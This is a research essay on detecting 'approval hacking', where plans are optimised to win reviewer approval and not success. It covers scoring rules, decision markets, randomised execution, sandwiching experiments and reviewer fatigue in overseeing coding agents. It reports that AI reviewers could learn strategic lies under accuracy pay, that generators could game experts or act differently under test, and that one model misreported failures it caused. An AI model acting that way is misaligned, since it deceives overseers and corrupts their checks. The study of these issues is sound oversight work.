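Some approved plans never produce a clear result. Bansal and colleagues left out 19 of their 288 ideas because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction. Csaszar and colleagues dropped a few projects from their second sample because the projects had disappeared from Kickstarter, and Manchuliantsau set aside five ventures with mixed results. These plans are unlikely to be typical. A company may well quietly abandon a persuasive plan that turns out to be unworkable, and leaving that plan out would hide the approval hacking the study is meant to measure.

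Suppose ten plans were each given an 80% chance of success, and four succeed, four fail and two have no result. Leaving out the two gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. An experimenter should report this range, and can narrow it by deciding in advance that a cancelled plan counts as a failure. Rejected plans leave a much larger gap, since none of them has a result.

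A substitute for the real outcome causes the most trouble when it is itself a form of approval. Kickstarter backers pay before the product exists, so the money raised shows how many people a campaign convinced, and the product may still arrive late or never. An exaggerated campaign could convince both the reviewer and the backers, and the reviewer's forecast would score well. Citations and venture funding have the same weakness. A better outcome would be whether backers received a working product by the promised date, though that takes longer to find out.

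Plans also change as they are carried out, though this may matter little for well-specified ideas. When Bansal and colleagues had two models carry out the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices to the models. A business plan leaves far more choices open. If a start-up succeeds after switching to a different product, its success doesn't show that the original plan was good.

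As in a sandbox, the main score should include plans that changed and judge them by the resolution rule fixed at the start. To help tell whether a success came from the original plan or from later changes to it, the company can ask the reviewer for a separate forecast of whether the team will still be following the plan after three months, given as a probability. It can also set early milestones, such as signing up 200 shops by March. A plan that misses its first milestones and is then rewritten has failed as a plan, even if the product later sells 50,000 units.

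## How can the plans that nobody carried out be scored?

Delayed scoring produces no results for the plans a company rejects. An experimenter can also run the rejected plans in a sandbox, but a company launches its product only once.

Suppose a company's manager has chosen one of four plans on 100 occasions, and 60 of the approved plans succeeded. The company then knows that 40% of approved plans failed, and it can also calculate the approval-outcome gap if the manager gave probabilities. But the false approval rate also depends on how many of the 300 rejected plans would have failed, which nobody knows. The rate is 12% (40 / 340) if all of them would have failed and 100% if none would have. Depending on the same unknown number, choosing at random would have produced between 15 and 90 successes on average, so the manager may have done much better than chance or much worse.

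Researchers who study bail and lending call this the *selective labels problem*. A judge never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Predicting these missing outcomes from similar approved cases is risky, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. A manager may likewise have rejected a plan because of something she knew about the sales team.

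Researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones where courts assign cases more or less at random. This could also work for plans that reviewers approve or reject one at a time. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 plans at random. The strict one approves 30, of which 20 succeed, and the lenient one approves 60, of which 30 succeed. If the lenient reviewer approves everything the strict one would, then the strict one would have rejected the lenient reviewer's extra 30 plans, 10 of which succeeded. The comparison gives no information about the 40 plans in every 100 that both would reject.

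### Why paying for accuracy can backfire

If a company pays an adviser for accurate forecasts of each plan's success, it can score only the forecast for the plan it carries out, and her forecasts influence which plan that is.

Suppose plan 1 succeeds half the time and plan 2 one time in ten. The company carries out the plan with the higher forecast and pays the adviser by the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. If she is honest, the company chooses plan 1. If she calls plan 1 hopeless, say with a 5% chance, the company chooses plan 2. Her expected scores are:

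honest: 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

dishonest: 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.33

The lie cuts the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 10%, but the adviser earns more. Nobody catches her, because nobody carries out plan 1 and her forecast for plan 2 was accurate. The Brier score has the same flaw, since the lie would improve her expected score from 0.25 to 0.09.

She gains because plan 2 is more predictable, not because it is worse. If the better plan had a 90% chance of success and the other a 10% chance, both would be equally predictable, and she would have no reason to talk the better one down. The conflict arises when even the best plan is uncertain and the others will probably fail, which may well be true of ambitious projects.

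This error would distort the forecasts that an experimenter needs to measure approval hacking. It is not itself approval hacking, because it comes from the adviser's incentives and not from how anyone selected or trained the plans. A model reviewer could learn the same behavior if its forecasts decide which plans go ahead and its developers reward accuracy on those plans.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a company always carries out the plan that looks best, no scoring rule can ensure that the adviser does best only by being honest about every plan. This is because her forecast for a plan that nobody will run can change without affecting her pay.

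It is easier to get an honest forecast for the chosen plan. Othman and Sandholm found a rule that gives the adviser a score of 2p − p² if the chosen plan succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is her forecast for that plan. An honest adviser expects a score of p², which is 0.25 for plan 1 and 0.01 for plan 2, so she no longer gains by steering the company towards plan 2. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends this rule to more than two outcomes, provided that the company can put a value on each. The rule works well for a company that only wants to pick the right plan. But the adviser gets the same score whether she gives plan 2 a 10% or a 40% chance, so her forecasts for rejected plans can't replace the missing outcomes.

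The problem returns when there are several advisers. In a *decision market*, advisers take turns revising a shared set of forecasts, and each earns the amount by which her revision improves the score. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last adviser agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 33%. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, nobody finds out whether solar would have made a profit, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

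### Giving every plan a chance

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly honest score exists whenever every plan has some chance of execution. The company could, for example, carry out the approved plan with probability 0.7 and each of three others with probability 0.1. But a lottery alone does not make honesty pay. Suppose plan 1 succeeds half the time and the other three plans one time in ten:

| Adviser's expected score | Honest | Calls plan 1 hopeless |
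|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.58 | −0.44 |
| Logarithmic score ÷ probability of execution | −1.67 | −2.50 |

In the first row, the adviser still benefits from the lie, because it makes the company less likely to carry out the unpredictable plan. The second row uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which divides each score by the chance that the company would carry out that plan. The lottery picks a plan with a 0.1 chance only a tenth of the time, but its score then counts ten times as much. On average, all four forecasts therefore count equally whichever plan the company approves, and understating plan 1's prospects only makes the adviser less accurate.

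Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. If students know which question is most likely to be marked, they neglect the others. But they have reason to work equally hard on every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she rarely marks.

The weighting also keeps advisers honest in a decision market, whereas other scores may not, even with a lottery. Chen and Kash describe a score that works for a single adviser but not for several. When the market correctly puts two plans at 80% and 70%, the next adviser earns the most by changing both to 75%, so the market no longer shows which plan is better.

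Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether simulated advisers learn what the theory predicts. The advisers drew coloured balls from two urns and forecast which urn was of the desired type. When the decision-maker picked the favourite 90% of the time and weighted the scores, the advisers learned to give almost perfectly accurate forecasts, though picking the other urn 10% of the time worsened the decision-maker's results. When the decision-maker always picked the favourite, some lone advisers learned to give the other urn forecasts that were too low. Most lone advisers became honest, even though lying would have earned them higher scores.

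That is only mildly reassuring. These advisers were simple formulas whose twelve weights were adjusted in small steps, and a small lie often doesn't change the decision. A language model that can reason about the scoring rule may find a lie that raises its score without having to get there in small steps.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

The same weights can fill in the missing results even if nobody pays the reviewer for forecasts. Suppose the company from the start of this section runs the lottery for another 100 launches, and that it happens to pick the approved plan exactly 70 times:

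| | Carried out | Failed | Estimated failures among all such plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plans | 70 | 28 | 28 / 0.7 = 40 |
| Rejected plans | 30 | 18 | 18 / 0.1 = 180 |

The false approval rate is 40 / 220, or 18%, whereas before it could have been anything from 12% to 100%. Without the weights, the company would have calculated 28 / 46, or 61%. The table also implies that 60% of approved plans and 40% of rejected ones succeed. A random choice among all four plans would therefore succeed 45% of the time, so the manager's judgement raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

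If the manager ranks all four plans, the company can also estimate the effect of less selection pressure. If she had chosen from only two of the four, picked at random, her top-rated plan would have won half the time, her second choice a third of the time and her third choice a sixth. The company can weight the success rates of those ranks by these shares to estimate the success rate of choosing from two plans, then compare it with the success rate of choosing from four. If approval is higher with four plans than with two but success is not, that is a sign of approval hacking. The company still can't measure recovery, because that requires knowing the best plan for each launch, and it never carries out more than one.

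### What the lottery costs

These estimates are imprecise because there are only 30 results for rejected plans. The 20-point difference between approved and rejected plans has a margin of error of 21 points. The company would need about 225 launches to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If it could carry out both an approved plan and a rejected one at each launch, 94 launches would be enough.

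The lottery also makes the company run plans that it expects to do worse. In this example, it gets 54 successes in 100 launches instead of 60. If the approved plans succeeded 50% of the time and the others 10%, it would get 38 instead of 50. As Chen and colleagues point out, the company may even have to run the plan it likes least.

An adviser paid by weighted scores also faces large swings in pay. If the lottery picks a rejected plan to which she honestly gave a 10% chance of success, and the plan succeeds, she scores ln 0.1 / 0.1 ≈ −23. If the company carries out an approved plan to which she gave a 50% chance, she scores about −1. Reducing each rejected plan's chance of being picked from 0.1 to 0.01 would prevent most of the bad launches. But her worst score would then be −230, and only about three launches in 100 would provide any information about rejected plans.

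The company also has to carry out whichever plan the lottery picks. If the manager would refuse to launch a terrible plan whenever the lottery picked it, the plan's real probability was zero, and no weight can correct for that. The sales department shouldn't know which plans came from the lottery, or it may put less effort into them.

### Making advisers compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows how to keep advisers honest about the best plan without running a worse one. Two or more advisers forecast the same plans, and each adviser's reward is her own score minus the average score of the others. An adviser no longer gains by steering the company towards a predictable plan, because doing so raises everyone's score equally.

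Suppose two advisers both know the true chances from the first example, and both call plan 1 hopeless. The company carries out plan 2 and each earns 0. This shared lie is unstable if the company believes the more favourable forecast, because either adviser could then do better by telling the truth about plan 1. The company would choose plan 1, the honest adviser would expect to score −0.69 and her rival −1.52, and she would earn the difference, 0.83.

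Hudson also trained small neural networks as advisers in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary accuracy scores, the networks learned to steer the decision-maker, whose results soon stopped improving. With competitive scores, the results kept improving. The proofs assume that all advisers have the same information, which is rarely true of people in a company. Two advisers could also agree to share their rewards and lie together.

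Competition does not produce reliable forecasts for the rejected plans. An adviser who is wildly wrong about a rejected plan gives her rival a chance to gain, but a modest error is not penalized. Hudson describes a rule that fixes this by always carrying out a plan on which the advisers disagree. However, real advisers nearly always disagree slightly, so the choice of plan would have little to do with its quality.

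All these scores encourage advisers to report what they believe, but approval hacking works by giving them false beliefs. If bold sales forecasts mislead both advisers, they will honestly recommend the boldest plan, and its failure may reveal the mistake. But if both underrate a dull plan, competition between them won't get it carried out. Randomised execution can reveal this error because it produces results that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

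### Outcomes that do not depend on the choice

Another solution is to score advisers on something the company can measure for every plan. It could show the advertisement from each of the four launch plans to a separate random group of 500 customers and count the pre-orders. Advisers would forecast the pre-orders for each plan. Ordinary accuracy scores would work again because all four results would exist whichever plan the company chose. The weakness is that pre-orders, like pledges on Kickstarter, are a form of approval.

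*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) develops a general theory of such arrangements under the name *settlement factorization*. An adviser's report may affect the result used to pay her only by influencing the company's decision. This rule matters when the result can't be measured directly and, for instance, a language model judges from documents whether a plan worked. If the documents include the adviser's report, she can write it to sway the model's judgment.

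Della Penna calculates how much of this influence an honest arrangement can tolerate. Honesty remains the best policy if:

advantage of honesty > private gain + 2 × L × ε

The advantage of honesty is how much more an adviser expects to earn by being honest than by being dishonest when her report can't sway the judge. The private gain is whatever she gets from steering the decision, such as a bigger budget for her department. L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment. ε is the largest difference, in probability, between the judge's verdicts and those of an agreed reference procedure that the adviser's report can't influence.

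Suppose payments range from $0 to $1,000, ε is 0.05, and the adviser would gain $50 from a particular decision. For the guarantee to hold, honesty must be worth more to her than $50 + 2 × $1,000 × 0.05 = $150. Doubling all payments doubles both the advantage of honesty and the $100 allowance for a judge she can sway, so higher pay can offset her private interest but not her influence over the judge. If honesty is worth only $90 at the original rates, no pay rise will restore the guarantee. Using the reference procedure in a random share of cases would restore it, if the share is large enough and the adviser can't predict which cases will be chosen. Della Penna's results are purely mathematical, and estimating ε for a real judge would take careful experiments.

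When the company knows an adviser's private interest, it can also pay her to give it up. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out such payments for forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect. One example is a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that a mayor would rent if it rained. Such payments could work for a forecast of next year's economic growth, but not for a forecast of a plan's own sales.

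### Near-ties and small pilots

Randomising only between plans that the reviewer rates about equally lowers the expected success rate much less than a full lottery does. If she gives one plan a 62% chance of success and another 60%, tossing a coin instead of picking the higher-rated plan lowers the chance of success by one percentage point on average, by her own estimate. This method can't measure how often she rejects good plans outright, because those plans never enter the draw.

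Near-ties can still provide a good test for approval hacking. The company could pair a plan from the original generator with an equally rated one from the generator trained on approval, then carry out one of the two at random. If the trained generator's plans were less successful over many launches, that would suggest that training had inflated their ratings. The same test can compare plans that make bold forecasts with plans that make cautious ones.

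A small pilot can provide results for plans that the reviewer firmly rejected. The company would pick one of the three rejected launch plans at random and try it in one city, and try the approved plan in another. Picking the most promising rejected plan would make the reviewer's other rejections look worse than they were. The company would assign the cities at random too, so that both plans have the same chance of getting the richer city.

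Some plans do worse in a pilot than they would in a full launch. A plan that relies on national television advertising, for example, may fail in a single city but succeed across the country. Approved plans eventually get both a pilot and a full launch, so the company can check how well pilots predict launch results, but only for the kinds of plan it approves.

### When a failed plan does lasting harm

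Full randomisation suits plans that are cheap, frequent and easy to reverse, such as advertising campaigns and website changes. A hospital replacing its patient records system cannot accept a one-in-ten chance of carrying out a plan that would probably lose data, even if the result would be useful to researchers.

The hospital could exclude every plan it would be unwilling to carry out, then randomise among the rest. Hudson proved that, under the same assumptions as before, this limited lottery still gives competing advisers a strict incentive to be honest about every plan in the draw. The false approval rate would then cover only those plans.

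The hospital could test the excluded plans without using them on patients. It could rehearse them and the approved plan on a copy of its records and count the errors in each. A rehearsal might miss problems that arise only when doctors use the new system under pressure, but it could show that reviewers had excluded a safe plan because it was badly explained.

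## Can expert judgement stand in for the outcome?

When a plan is too dangerous, slow or expensive to carry out even as a test, an experimenter can ask experts who know more than the reviewer to judge it. If training a generator raises the reviewer's approval but not the experts' ratings, that is a sign of approval hacking, provided the experts can tell which plans would work.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians join only at the end, to grade the result. Everyone will be in the non-experts' position if models come to outperform the best experts, but in this experiment the clinicians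 can still catch the non-experts' mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified it by using answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to skim. They could chat with an Anthropic model that was often wrong and far weaker than today's models.

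| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, which Bowman and colleagues found encouraging. But they left out one participant per task who had beaten the model unaided, so each result comes from only four people. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a plan reviewer rarely does. They were also sometimes far too confident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

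*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. With this strategy, a person and a model can do better together than either does alone, without the person getting better at spotting the model's errors, but only while the person knows things that the model doesn't.

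### The same design for plans

For the product launch, a sandwiching experiment would have five steps:

1. A generator writes launch plans before and after training on managers' approval, and the experimenter mixes the two sets.
2. Managers with no marketing experience give each plan a probability of success. They may use any help that the experiment is meant to test, but they can't ask an expert.
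3. Marketing specialists answer the same question about the same plans. They have more time and more evidence, such as the results of earlier launches, but they don't see the managers' scores or know which plans came from the trained generator.
4. The experimenter keeps the specialists' ratings out of the generator's training and out of any selection among plans, as with a hidden outcome check.
5. The experimenter compares how much each group's ratings changed.

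| Managers' approval | Experts' ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise as much | Better plans, or plans that mislead both groups |
| Rises | Stay the same | Approval hacking, or experts who can't tell the plans apart |
| Rises | Fall | Approval hacking, unless the experts merely dislike the new style |

The experimenter can test whether the experts can tell good plans from bad ones by having them also rate some old plans with known results and some sound plans with a serious flaw inserted. If the experts rate the failed and flawed plans as highly as the rest, their unchanged ratings of the trained generator's plans don't show whether training changed the plans' quality.

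### Why help from a model did not help

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, on answers rather than plans, to see whether people can do better than just consulting a model. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), so few participants would know the answers. Each question had two options. The model's answer was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right more often than not.

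In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They made a guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read an argument for each of the two options before the chat.

In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and its explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten did the research without any AI.

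| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First experiment, before the chat | 55% |
| First experiment, after the chat | 69% |
| First experiment, after two arguments and the chat | 73% |
| Second experiment, GPT-4's answer and research | 74% |
| Second experiment, with the list of points as well | 73% |
| Second experiment, research without AI | 73% |
| The model's own answers, in both experiments | 75% |

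No group did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model. Neither form of extra help significantly changed overall accuracy.

In the first experiment, the model's own answer to one of each participant's four questions was wrong. Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. A manager can't rely on contradictions to spot a bad launch plan, because the plan may be consistent.

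Reading the two arguments made people follow the model less, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. But the method would be easy to try with plans, by giving the manager the best case against each plan as well as the case for it.

In the second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A manager might likewise become more confident in a plan after confirming its figures for market size and competitors' prices, even though the plan will fail because few customers will switch brands.

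The list of points was also not very good. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points would be useful to a non-expert. In the first wave of the experiment, people who had the list did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%).

The ten people without AI were as accurate on average as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 88% and 90% right, more than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have brought nearly everyone's accuracy closer to the model's. Ten people are too few to be sure, but this is a good reason to have the experts record their own ratings before they see the managers' choices.

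### Specifications for websites

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to something closer to a plan, a specification that tells developers what website to build. The system divides the job into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user chooses from or ranks a set of options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system adapts the remaining questions to these answers, then writes the specification.

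In their test, Zhou and colleagues wrote specifications of 37 real websites and treated each one as what a user has in mind. The user begins with a vague request, such as one for a site where people can share recipes. The score is the fraction of the specification's requirements that the finished document meets.

| Model that writes the specification | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
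|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the tree's gain over ordinary conversation for Gemini, which did worse with ordinary conversation than with none. Compared with no conversation, the tree improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 4% for Claude and 19% for Gemini.

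Hardly any lay users or experts took part. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users, and a Qwen model graded the documents against a list of requirements. The simulated users agreed with human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% agreement among the annotators. One human non-expert worked through ten cases, and the scores again rose with the number of questions.

In the part most relevant to approval hacking, Zhou and colleagues trained the model that asks the questions, rewarding it only for getting fewer "don't care" answers. The grader then scored the specifications separately. A sandwiching test of approval hacking needs this structure, with training on a lay signal and grading by someone else. The average score rose slightly, from about 0.53 to 0.54, so there was no sign of approval hacking. Scores fell on two of the three parts of the specification that the training hadn't covered, but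 they rose on all parts when GPT-5 wrote the documents.

This is weak reassurance. The simulated users had the full specification in front of them, so nobody could talk them into wanting a different website, which could easily happen to a real customer. The score also has no penalty for unnecessary features, so a document that lists every possible feature would score well, although a company would have to pay to build them all. Even a specification that matches the customer's wishes exactly can describe a website that nobody visits.

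### Can experts predict which ideas work?

An expert who grades a launch plan has no answer key or list of requirements and has to predict what will happen. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took 45 pairs of ideas from published papers on language models and asked researchers which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. About two-thirds of them had published on their topic.

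The majority of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true rate for experts like these could be anywhere from 34% to 63%. Even 63% would be poor accuracy for verdicts meant to replace the outcome.

Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60.0%. But Wen, Si and colleagues picked these experts using their scores on the same pairs, so the optimizer's curse inflates the result. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. So the 60% is no evidence that any of the experts had skill.

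The experts didn't agree much either. On average, each gave the same answer as the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would reach 69%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right for 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), but its lead over the experts could be luck. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time, so descriptions of ideas contain useful clues about which will work.

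The experts may have done badly partly because both ideas in every pair were good enough to appear in a paper, and because nine minutes is a short time to compare them. They would probably find it easier to reject a hopeless plan. But other experts scored proposals that 43 researchers later carried out, and those scores also predicted the results poorly. The lay participants in Planorama, too, picked the better plan at close to the rate expected by chance.

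The experts were also often misled when the idea with more mathematics did worse. A generator could learn to exploit this by adding mathematics to its proposals. Expert ratings would then rise along with lay approval, and the proposals would appear to have improved in a sandwiching experiment.

### When the graders disagree

The result can also depend on who grades the plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected one-page plans for eight research projects. For each project, a researcher who works on the topic and three AI models from 2025 each wrote one plan from the same title, background and goal. Four physicists, all co-authors of the paper, and two newer AI models scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

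| Reviewer | Average for human plans | Average for AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.5 | 4.4 |

An experimenter who used the physicists as the experts would conclude that the AI plans were as good as the human ones. With either model as the expert, the AI plans would seem much better.

Liu and colleagues call the difference a pro-AI bias. They may be right, but nobody carried out the plans, so the physicists could equally have underrated the AI plans. The physicists recognised 79% of these as AI-written, and some may have marked them down for it. They were not always specialists in the topic, and they often disagreed with one another.

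Two findings make it more plausible that the models scored plans higher for tidy presentation. Their scores favoured the AI plans by about 1.2 points on clarity and on listing the necessary resources, but by only 0.6 to 0.75 points on choice of methods and on feasibility. Physicists' reasons for guessing that a plan was AI-written included a too-clean look, round-number timelines and irrelevant tools.

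Parts of these plans would be easy to check. A student could find out whether the data sets in each plan exist and contain what the plan needs, then try the first step and see whether it takes as long as planned. This could show whether the physicists or the models are better judges of feasibility, though not which plan leads to the best science.

### Do experts still know more than the models?

Sandwiching needs experts who can see faults that the model can't. Such experts are becoming harder to find, but they still exist for some kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that the group expects of its employees.

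An earlier round of these tests included planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A lay reader might well have believed this, but Epoch's staff saw that the set-up had caused the failures.

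Epoch's standard is the judgement of its staff, and comparisons with measured results are less clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored experiments by their results, Claude Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the best human experts at choosing what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the opposite for inventing a new training technique. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique that people had published, but that technique was a known success, and most human ideas would also fall short of it.

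If no one knows more than the model, an experimenter can still create a gap between reviewers and experts by giving the experts more time and information. Bowman and colleagues did this with the reading task, which most educated adults can do if they have time to read the whole story. For launch plans, reviewers might get ten minutes and the text of the plan, while equally experienced colleagues get two days, past sales data and the results of a small customer survey. This shows whether approval hacking depends on reviewers being rushed or lacking facts, but it can't reveal flaws that even the better-informed group would miss.

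### Checking the experts against a sample of outcomes

Experts are probably most useful when a plan breaks a known rule, for example by including an unlawful contract term or a step that needs data nobody has. They are likely to be least useful when success depends on how customers or competitors respond or how an experiment turns out, because their judgement is then just another forecast.

Even experts with some skill make approval hacking hard to detect. Suppose they approve 70% of the plans that would work and 40% of those that would fail. If s is the share of plans that would work, the share that the experts approve is:

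expert approval = 0.7 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.3 × s

If training on managers' approval lowers s from 50% to 40%, expert approval falls only from 55% to 52%. Experts would need to grade about 4,300 plans from each generator to give the experimenter the usual 80% chance of detecting this fall. Carrying out about 390 plans from each would give the same chance of detecting the ten-point fall in s. Expert grading is therefore cheaper only if grading a plan costs less than about an eleventh as much as carrying it out.

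A small change in the experts' error rate can hide the fall completely. If experts approve 45% of the trained generator's failing plans instead of 40%, their overall approval rate is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 55%, the same as before training.

The experimenter can guard against this by carrying out a random sample of plans from each generator, including plans that the experts rejected. Survey statisticians use a method called double sampling to combine such a sample with the ratings of all the plans:

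estimated success rate = success rate in the sample + b × (expert approval of all plans − expert approval of the sample)

Here b is the success rate of approved plans minus that of rejected ones, measured in the same sample. Suppose the company carries out 100 of a generator's 2,000 plans and 45 succeed. The experts had approved 60% of the sample but only 55% of all 2,000, so the sample was probably a little better than average. If b is 0.3, the estimated success rate for all 2,000 is 45% + 0.3 × (55% − 60%) = 43.5%. The experimenter has to do this separately for each generator, because training may have changed how often the experts are wrong.

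If the experts can't tell good plans from bad, b is close to zero and the estimate is simply the result of the sample, so poor experts do little harm. Skilled experts reduce the number of plans the company has to carry out, at most by a share equal to the square of the correlation between their verdicts and the outcomes. The table gives rough figures for detecting the same fall of ten points, if the experts grade far more plans than the company carries out:

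| Working plans approved | Failing plans approved | Correlation | Plans to carry out per generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert grading | No expert grading | – | 390 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 386 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.3 | 355 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 140 |

The closest existing check tested a model instead of experts. Wen, Si and colleagues gave their trained system 33 ideas that researchers had already carried out for the study of AI and human proposals, and asked it to predict whether each would beat the standard method it was meant to improve on. The system was right for 21 (63.6%). That may not be much of an achievement, because always predicting that the standard method would win would do as well if 21 of the ideas had failed.

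For the AI-written proposals in that study, experts' predictions of effectiveness correlated at only 0.17 with the scores the proposals received after they were carried out. Predictions that accurate would reduce the number of plans a company needs to carry out by about 3%, so the company would probably learn more by spending the experts' fees on carrying out a few more plans.

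## How can such tests be taken into real plan review?

A company has to test its reviewers at work to find out how well they resist approval hacking. Most participants in these experiments judged a few plans and had little else to do, whereas a manager may approve plans all day, nearly all of them sound, and go months without seeing one fail. A short study is also unlikely to include a disaster, and a generator may behave differently when it can detect a test.

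### How people review plans at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many put real effort into the plan, drafting it with the agent, questioning its choices and splitting the work into small tasks. But they rarely watch the agent carry the plan out. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." Several judge the result largely by the plan, assuming that the agent followed it.

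That assumption is risky because the general-purpose agents Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans. The assumption also means a developer who approves a flawed plan may miss the flaw again when reviewing the code. Some developers trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about, such as an unfamiliar software library. One felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although Zhou found that models from different AI developers often accept the same wrong answer. The interviews can't show how many bad plans pass review, and developers with larger tasks or fewer resources may work differently.

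People who approve many requests may also stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests to run a command or change a file, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to read plans more carefully than requests. But they may reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because they noticed it would fail.

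An experiment described in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

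Airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags, can tire quickly too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, summarises a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. The EU lets them inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

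Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as follows:

chance of catching a dangerous action after k reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − C))

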